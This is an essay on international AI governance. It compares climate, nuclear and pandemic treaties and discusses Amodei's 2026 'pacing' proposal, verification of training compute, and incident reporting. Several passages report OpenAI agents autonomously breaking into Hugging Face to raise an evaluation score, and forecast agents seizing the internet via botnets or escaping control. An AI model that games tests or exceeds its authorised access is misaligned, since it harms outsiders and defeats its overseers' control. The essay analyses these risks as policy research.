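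Nordhaus's results suggest that the club might secure better testing but not a slowdown. Tests and audits cost little compared with the revenue from a market of more than two billion people, so most commercial developers would probably accept them. Delaying the best models for a year would cost far more, and a company in a close race might leave the market rather than comply.

The middle powers would also be threatening to refuse AI that they need. In June, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models, though it was later allowed to restore access, according to The Tribune's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security; need “institutionalised” public-private cooperation*. Washington could similarly cut off countries that excluded American companies, and hospitals and banks there would lose tools for finding security flaws before attackers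 do. The club could not easily replace those tools, because the United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity.

A Chinese company that sells online services abroad would have a reason to comply with the club's rules, but one that gives its model weights away has less revenue to lose. The club could forbid banks and government agencies to use untested models, but criminals would download them anyway. Restricting market access is therefore a weak way to counter the threat from non-state actors, the threat that first gave the United States and China a reason to talk. It works better for reducing accidents in products that ordinary businesses buy.

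A condition on sales would also not cover everything that happens before a sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. The club would have to make market access depend on how a company develops and tests its models, including those it never sells, and auditors would need to enter laboratories in the United States and China. Either government could refuse them entry on national security grounds. A club of middle powers could therefore influence American and Chinese companies but not bind the two states, especially in their military programmes.

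### Is climate diplomacy a record of failure?

The most damaging criticism of all these models is that climate diplomacy has fallen short of its own goals. Chesterman warns that governments struggle even with climate change, a slow-moving problem on which scientists largely agree. He adds that there is no such consensus on AI, and that governments are even less willing to coordinate on it. If climate diplomacy has failed under easier conditions, copying it for AI looks unwise.

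UNEP's latest report supports much of this criticism. Global emissions reached an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the record set the year before. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said of the 1.5°C limit, "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed", according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. Nobody knows whether countries can remove from the air and store the roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide needed to bring warming back down to 1.5°C by 2100.

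Defenders of climate diplomacy reply that it has still reduced projected emissions. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, scientists expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. On current policies, they now expect 2.8°C. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP says the agreement played a key role in this drop and in the growth of renewable energy.

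The improvement of 0.2 to 0.7°C is substantial. UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so the improvement is roughly equivalent to avoiding 10 to 35 years of such emissions. It is harder to say how much of it is due to diplomacy. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same period, partly because China supported its manufacturers for its own economic reasons. But the agreement probably had some effect, because it gave investors and governments a reason to expect demand for clean energy to grow.

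Partial success may be worth less on AI than on climate change. Every tenth of a degree of warming that countries avoid reduces the damage, even if they miss their target. Limits on AI misuse can help in the same way, because a few more months before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones give defenders time to repair their software. But with loss of control, a single accident might do most of the harm, and if an agreement covered nine of the ten leading developers, the tenth could still cause it.

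## The 2026 call to slow AI development, national rivalry and verification

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies and governments to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he used national security to support two policies that are in tension: the United States should seek joint limits on AI with China, and democracies should stay as far ahead of China as possible. Replies from Washington and Beijing also cited security, mostly to reject a slowdown.

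### A breach without an enemy

The essay was partly a response to the July breach of Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents acted autonomously to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. No hostile state, terrorist group or criminal took part.

Security policy usually assumes an opponent whom a government can threaten, punish or bargain with. This danger came instead from an American company's own test, and a larger American lead over China would not have prevented it. The breach is therefore better evidence for cooperation on accidents than against terrorists.

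Sam Altman of OpenAI said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training its models. He later suggested that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer among the signatories. Anthropic endorsed the petition, arguing that the world needs tools to slow AI development deliberately. Some signatories wanted an actual slowdown. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

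### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those in July, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He accepts that the July breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

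He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he does not mean halting training. He means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm it. His plan has three steps:

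1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the research group METR, access like an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. They could publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information.
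2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The US government would have to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments negotiate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares with SALT, the American–Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles.

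Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Infobae points out that letting outsiders watch a company is not the same as slowing it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work. He also proposed that American law require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

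Some critics object to who is making the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. His objection is strongest against the second step, in which rivals would jointly set limits that could also protect their market position, and weaker against rules that a legislature writes and a public agency enforces.

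### Keeping a lead and spending it

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. His reasons, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), are that Chinese developers would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid and that, if they succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

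These aims do not contradict each other in principle, because the leader can use its lead time to work on safety. But the lead may be too short for Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, so by his own rule American companies could slow by about half a year. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from Chinese restraint, and the export controls meant to widen the lead make China less willing to hold back.

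The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the trailing player sprints to catch up. That outcome ends when the trailing player becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The article criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, though shared data might do more to change China's view of the danger.

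Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead would make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advance. He also thinks Amodei is inconsistent in treating AI as a technology that could escape human control when discussing safety, but as an obedient weapon when discussing China.

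Others have suggested ways around the conflict between the two aims. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, would instead change the language used about China. He accepts that the export controls may be sound but thinks China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He cites research that found negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperation, though he concedes that it did not study political leaders.

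ChinaTalk challenges the assumption that China would keep going at the same speed if the United States slowed down. Chinese developers save effort by following American ones closely, using distillation, proven efficiency gains and published ideas. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies limited their computing power, they would lose some of their lead, but probably not all of it. If they kept developing new models but released them later, the real gap might stay the same or grow. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would do without American models to follow, but it weakens the claim that the United States needs China's agreement before it can regulate its own companies.

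### How Washington and Beijing replied

President Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

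House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed regulations into law, the country would "lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. Senator Ted Cruz had made the case more crudely the week before, possibly before the essay appeared, saying that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

Like Amodei, these politicians think AI could decide the balance of military power, and they fear a Chinese lead. A larger prize creates a stronger reason to race for it, even if the race is dangerous. In the Leuven model, a slogan such as "whoever wins AI, wins" means the winner gets the greatest possible advantage, which leaves the least room for an agreement that both players would rationally accept.

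David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the White House's AI czar, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI set the frontier and so could slow it without new laws. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him telling them to "go ahead". If they refused to act until they got the regulations they preferred, he would take their warnings as an attempt to control their regulators or influence an election. He also thought they had commercial reasons to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to lawsuits.

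That last argument works better for customers than for bystanders. The New Indian Express notes that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, who had not chosen the product and could not punish OpenAI by switching to another. Economists call such harm an externality, and carbon emissions are the standard example. Lawsuits can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only afterwards, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

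Two days after the essay appeared, Sacks warned that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. His two positions are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic and OpenAI set the frontier, their voluntary slowdown would give China much the same opportunity as a legally required one. If other American companies would take over the lead, then Anthropic and OpenAI cannot control the pace of frontier development alone, which is why Amodei wants coordination.

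China's Foreign Ministry also rejected the essay, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, ABC News reported. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Yet President Xi had himself warned in June about losing control of AI. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. China therefore objects mainly to who would set the limits and who would gain from them.

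Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach China. She suggests starting by addressing misuse by terrorists and exchanging technical information. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, favours the kind of parallel action that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, in which each country reduces the risks for its own security. This would not depend on trust between countries, but it would not restrain a government that believes speed is the best protection.

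### Deterrence instead of a slowdown

Eighteen months before Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) drew different conclusions from national security concerns in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper begins with the fear that a state with AI far beyond human ability could dominate all the others. It argues that rival states would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres.

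The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred both sides in the Cold War. A state would gain nothing from rushing for dominance if it expected rivals to disable its project. They therefore oppose an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The rest of the strategy is closer to Amodei's. Governments would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and requiring safeguards. Each country would also compete, for instance by making its own chips. On this view, rival powers can share an interest in non-proliferation while threatening each other's most ambitious projects.

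The best argument for deterrence is that it needs no treaty and little trust. It also accounts for the risk that a country falling behind may use force, which Amodei's plan to widen the lead could increase. But an AI project crosses no threshold as visible as a missile launch, so a government might sabotage an ordinary data centre by mistake or overlook a dangerous project in a well-hidden one. Deterrence also works only on people who choose to take a risk, so it may not prevent incidents like the July breach, which nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen.

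### The case for staying ahead

People who think the United States is safest in the lead can make a serious argument without calling AI risk a hoax. If dangerous AI is coming anyway, it matters who builds it first and how carefully. A country with a comfortable lead can delay a release to fix a problem, but a leader with a close rival is under pressure to give up safety, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A lead in hacking ability also gives a country's defenders time to repair their software.

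This argument holds only if the leader uses its lead for safety, which neither Trump nor Johnson proposed. Staying ahead also does not protect against an accident in a leading laboratory, such as the July breach, unless the developers there slow down.

Supporters of cooperation can answer that a race exposes every country, including those not competing, to the least careful competitor. No government wants to lose control of AI, so their case is strongest on that risk. It is weakest on military advantage, which every government wants for itself. Their case also assumes that slowing down would provide enough extra time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, slowing down by a year would only postpone the harm.

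Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both need to know what a rival is doing. The warning that China would race ahead would be weaker if the United States could tell whether China was keeping an agreement. Critics of AI treaties often argue that no country could verify this, and Amodei himself lists verification among the main difficulties of his third step.

### How governments check climate pledges

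Climate pledges depend first on national inventories, in which each government estimates its own emissions. Officials multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, using methods developed by the IPCC. Burning a tonne of typical hard coal, for example, releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a power station that burns a million tonnes a year emits about 2.4 million. Outsiders can compare these estimates with trade records and energy statistics.

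The Paris Agreement added a common reporting system. Countries report on their emissions and progress every two years, beginning at the end of 2024, although the poorest countries and small island states may report less often. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can then ask questions. The reviewers may point out gaps and errors, but they do not judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough.

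Self-reported figures can be badly wrong. In 2015 new Chinese statistics showed that the country had burned up to 17 percent more coal in some years than it had reported. Such corrections can take years, but coal use is hard to hide indefinitely because it leaves traces in mines, ports and power stations.

Satellites provide a check that does not depend on governments. They can detect large methane leaks from individual oil and gas sites. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to detect because the air already contains a lot of the gas, and plants and soils absorb and release more. Even a large city raises the concentration above it by only around one percent or less. Satellites can therefore catch some big errors in national inventories, but they cannot yet replace them.

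Air measurements have revealed at least one serious violation of an environmental treaty. Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions of this banned refrigerant had risen since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Rigby and colleagues traced 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), and emissions then fell. The researchers didn't need permission to enter any factory because the chemical had spread around the world.

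### What outsiders could count for AI

AI development produces no gas that a distant instrument can identify, but large-scale training needs equipment that outsiders can count.

| What to count | How to check it | What a check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Makers' sales records and inspections of data centres | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
| Data-centre power | Satellite images and electricity records | What the computers are being used for |
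| Training compute | Developers' logs, compared with their chips and power use | Runs that a developer splits up or disguises |
| Safety practices | Evaluators working inside the company | Projects that the company hides from them |

Chips are the best starting point for verification. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. A register could record where each chip goes, and inspectors could later check that it is still there. However, smugglers already get some chips past export controls, and foreign governments can only estimate how many chips China makes for itself.

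Power use could reveal a large data centre that a government has not declared, but it would reveal little about the work inside. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. SALT limited missiles that satellites could count, but nobody has built an instrument to measure the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to the same article, the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

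Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing information by comparing a company's records with its practices, but their independence is a problem. According to The New Indian Express, Sacks has said that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Amodei's model for the role is the bank examiner, who works for the regulator rather than the bank. A public agency could choose and pay the evaluators, perhaps with money from a levy on all developers. That would make them more credible in the United States, but it would not get American evaluators into a Chinese laboratory or Chinese evaluators into Anthropic. Nuclear inspectors have faced similar resistance from governments that want to protect their secrets.

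### Why a fixed training limit goes out of date

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, looks like the nearest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose that governments forbid any training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that they choose this number because it is what a dangerous capability currently requires. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years the same capability needs

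10²⁶ / rᵗ

operations. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to 3 times a year. After two years at 3 times a year, the capability needs 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. If AI systems speed up research so much that efficiency improves 16 times a year, it needs 10²⁶ / 256, or about 4 × 10²³.

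The difference is easier to grasp in equipment. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 achieves in training, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A run of 100 days would then need the following:

| | At the start | After two years at 3 times a year | After two years at 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
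| Chips | 29,000 | 3,200 | 110 |
| Power | 40 megawatts | 4.5 megawatts | 0.16 megawatts |

At the start, inspectors would be looking for a large industrial site. Two years later, they would be looking for an ordinary data centre in the slower case, or a single room in the faster case. Satellites and electricity records would be useless for finding a single room.

A second weakness of a fixed limit is that a developer who stays just below 10²⁶ operations gets more from them every year. After two years, 10²⁶ operations would achieve what 9 × 10²⁶ would have achieved at the start, or about 2.6 × 10²⁸ in the faster case. The limit would therefore slow the most advanced developers without stopping them, and it would become less effective over time at keeping a known dangerous capability from everyone else. The harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does not grow as power stations improve.

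Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to guess the rate of progress, and a lower limit would cover many more companies and universities. The calculation is also simplified, because efficiency may improve faster for some abilities than others, and developers can make a model more capable after its main training run. A treaty would have to count that later work too.

Anthropic saw part of this problem in June, when it proposed American rules for developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have very large revenues or research budgets. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wanted to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on what models can do. A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but outsiders would need access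 to the models to apply it. There is also no common test, although The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution.

A limit on risk itself would be harder still to verify. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this its best guess at the ideal system, with outside assessors enforcing a maximum such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. Over a year, that is about an 11 percent risk, which few people would knowingly accept. The project admits that its system would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to carry out well. Assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, so two honest teams' estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

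### Where AI is easier to check than emissions

AI's main advantage over climate change as a subject for international cooperation is that there are fewer places to inspect. Frontier models are trained in a limited number of very large data centres, using chips from a few manufacturers. Governments could station inspectors at each data centre for a small fraction of what it costs, but they could not station one on every farm that emits greenhouse gases.

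This advantage is greatest for new frontier models, because developers who want to surpass everyone else still need enormous amounts of compute. The United States and China could begin an agreement by declaring their largest data centres, registering new chips and letting outsiders check the totals. They would have to renew it often as efficiency improved. The agreement could also give each government early warning if the other was preparing to break out, which would reduce the pressure to race on suspicion alone.

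Checks of this kind would do little about models that already exist. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a copy fits on ordinary storage drives, and satellites cannot detect it. Verification is therefore more practical for frontier development, which the United States and China least want to restrict, than for the spread of models to criminals and terrorists, which both say they want to prevent.

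## Nuclear and disease control as alternative analogies

Climate treaties have no mechanism for keeping a capability away from a hostile group. Warming is a side effect of burning coal for electricity, whereas a terrorist intends harm and will look for the country or developer with the weakest controls. Governments have more relevant experience in nuclear security, where they guard materials against terrorists, and in public health, where the danger multiplies as it spreads. In May 2023, AI company heads and scientists signed a joint warning that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention climate change. The Elders, a group of former presidents and other public figures, cited that warning in a call for global cooperation.

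### Resolution 1540

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to passing on nuclear technology, which had gone to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had used private companies in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia, and weak export laws had made this easier. On 28 April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. It gives governments three main duties:

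1. They must not help non-state actors to develop, obtain, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of this, or to assist or finance it.
3. They must account for and secure related materials, guard the places that hold them, and control borders and exports.

Each government had six months to send its first report to a committee of the Council's members. Experts compare the reports with a long checklist of laws and controls. Nearly every government has now reported at least once, though many were late. The committee can ask for more information and connect countries that need help with those offering it. It cannot impose penalties, and it visits a country only by invitation. A government can therefore pass a suitable law, report it and never enforce it.

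Some governments also disliked how the Council made these rules. Pakistan, a member at the time, voted for the resolution but objected to the Council legislating for countries that had no vote. Developing countries made a similar complaint about the climate debate three years later.

Resolution 1540 already covers a terrorist who makes a biological weapon with the help of AI, because it applies whatever tools the terrorist uses. It has no provisions specific to AI models, but its definition of related materials includes technology on a country's own control list, so a government could cover model weights by adding them to its list. The United States took a similar step in January 2025, with a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

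A new resolution that made governments regulate AI models would need stronger enforcement than Resolution 1540. IPS Journal mentions the Financial Action Task Force, which governments founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, as an example of how quickly governments can create a new body. The task force's members examine whether each other's laws work in practice, and it publishes a list of countries with serious gaps. Banks are then more careful with customers from those countries, which gives their governments a reason to close the gaps. An AI version could warn chip sellers and cloud companies about countries that do not control their AI developers. This would put little pressure on China, which has its own chipmakers and cloud companies.

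### Zheng's three pillars

Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the Brookings–Tsinghua collection, argues that nuclear controls indirectly limited terrorists' access to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt mainly with states, but decades of practice produced a system with three parts. Strict controls on materials and technology made a bomb hard to acquire. Export controls and security conventions obliged governments to regulate companies, institutions and individuals on their territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

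Zheng does not think this system can be applied directly to AI, which is cheap to start using, has both civilian and harmful uses, and is already a commercial product. Models, computing power and data are spread across civilian industries, often beyond effective government oversight, so limits on quantities or materials will not be enough. AI also weakens the usual methods of counterterrorism, which track physical materials, money and an organisation's members. With AI, a small group can do more harm without buying much or recruiting anyone.

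The duties on governments look easiest to transfer. An AI developer has offices, staff and computers in some country, and that country's government can regulate the developer before it publishes a model. The shared norm is harder to apply than Zheng suggests. Nobody has a legitimate reason to help terrorists build a nuclear bomb, but cybersecurity defenders ask AI models to find software flaws every day. Governments would have to agree on which requests a model should refuse, and from whom.

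Zheng would therefore focus on preventing the most catastrophic uses of AI rather than denying countries the technology altogether, a distinction that matters to poorer countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while the others renounced them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Countries without frontier AI developers would probably also want something in return for accepting restrictions. Qi Haotian, another contributor, warns that a regime built only on restriction could widen the technology gap.

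### Why copying defeats nuclear-style inspection

Afina and Lewis (2023) opposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a Chatham House commentary published that June. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and leave measurable traces, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny amounts. AI is general-purpose software, and open models make it even harder to contain.

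Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that a stolen kilogram is missing from the place it came from. Inspectors compare a site's records with what they measure there:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock = material unaccounted for

If a nuclear facility's measured stock falls short of its records by more than measurement error can explain, someone may have taken material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the model leaves the developer's original in place, so the same comparison would show nothing missing, though a security team might notice the transfer.

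The IAEA's inspections were also designed mainly to catch governments that divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country is responsible for protecting its material from thieves. A similar agency for AI would therefore be an odd choice for stopping terrorists, even if model weights were as scarce as plutonium.

The objection that models can be copied is weaker against monitoring the training of new ones, because training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, as Afina and Lewis accept. Nuclear controls are therefore a better guide to protecting closed models and monitoring large training runs than to restricting open models.

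Afina and Lewis prefer other models, including the American drug regulator's staged release and audits, the European laboratory for genetically modified food, and an international body inspired by the IPCC. These suit companies that need permission to sell a product, but they would not stop an attacker from downloading a foreign AI model.

The two authors also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI and that such fears distracted people from existing harms. The events of 2026 make the first claim a weaker reason for delay, although catastrophe is still a forecast. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as a pretext to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

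Many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are comparing the scale of the danger, not the means of control. A former British defence secretary, writing for the London defence institute RUSI, calls superintelligent AI a threat "analogous in scale" to nuclear war. In October 2026, a commission of health experts identified 17 threats, of which only nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI could cause extinction this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. An accompanying editorial in The Lancet called both unlikely. The commission wanted collective action on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, so the need to cooperate doesn't help in choosing between the analogies.

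*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of 43 scholarly works, defends a limited use of the comparison. Although the technologies differ, nuclear history can provide warnings about failed approaches and make ambitious proposals easier to consider. It can also suggest ways for rivals to work together. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy points out that American and Soviet experts cooperated on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. He thinks American and Chinese experts could similarly compare ways of testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons.

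### The case for treating AI risk like a pathogen

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that people judged the September summit between Trump and Xi by the wrong standard, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A handful of states own the world's nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, but most AI risk is different. Yang wanted an early-warning system, but by several accounts he cites, the new incident channel is for now an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

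His evidence for how AI spreads comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many models. Chinese models grew from a small minority of its traffic in February to a majority in September, and they handled about two-thirds of the traffic in what the company calls the Global South. One marketplace cannot represent all use of AI, and these figures do not measure misuse. But they suggest how quickly users in many countries can adopt a model without any government deciding that they should.

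A published model resembles a pathogen in that nobody can recall every copy. Health officials facing an outbreak try to detect it early, warn others and protect the people at risk. Qi sees a useful parallel in the networks that connect health authorities, research laboratories, international organisations and private companies, though he cautions that they do not transfer directly to AI. He also wants help for developing countries, where even a small group with AI could cause great disruption because the authorities have few means to respond.

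The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations, which its members revised in 2005, show what an early-warning rule can look like. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. For other events, a government asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
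- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports. The US–China channel has no published equivalent of these questions. Questions for AI might include whether a system had escaped its operator's control, whether it had affected essential services, and whether other countries' computers had the same weakness. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wants such clear triggers for AI and biology, so that action begins before a crisis.

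Developers of closed models can provide some of the earliest warnings. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, of people who hid their locations and sought Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. If Anthropic shared such information with its competitors, these users would find it harder to switch to another service. But no company sees what people ask an open-weight model on their own machines, so an attack planned this way may go undetected until it happens. Unlike an ordinary virus, attackers can also choose targets that nobody is monitoring.

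Disease control is a direct defence against biological attacks as well as an analogy. Hospitals, vaccines and monitoring are needed whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and whichever AI model an attacker used. Governments can improve them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and there is plenty to improve. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that existing biological monitoring systems failed.

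### How rivals have reported outbreaks and accidents

The eradication of smallpox during the Cold War is the most hopeful example of cooperation against disease. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States contributed money and experts. The last natural case occurred in 1977. But working together against a shared danger did not stop the Soviet military from secretly producing smallpox as a weapon.

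Governments have been much less open about their own accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. A government whose secret AI project caused an accident would have the same reasons to hide it.

*China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) compares AI incident reporting with American–Soviet work on nuclear safety and argues that such reporting does not require shared laws. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, is a less encouraging precedent. Soviet authorities said nothing in public about the explosion of April 1986 until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory would not leave fallout in neighbouring countries, so the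 victims might notice an intrusion without knowing who was responsible.

China's record on reporting new diseases is mixed. The first cases of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in November 2002, but the WHO did not get an official report until February. That experience led to the stricter International Health Regulations of 2005, though these gave the WHO no power to inspect or punish. In December 2019 the WHO still learned of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan from public sources. Chinese laboratories then had the genome of the new coronavirus for more than a week before a scientist in Shanghai released it without permission on 11 January. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day.

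The United States has weakened the network too. It ended the posting of an American epidemiologist at China's disease control agency a few months before the pandemic, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

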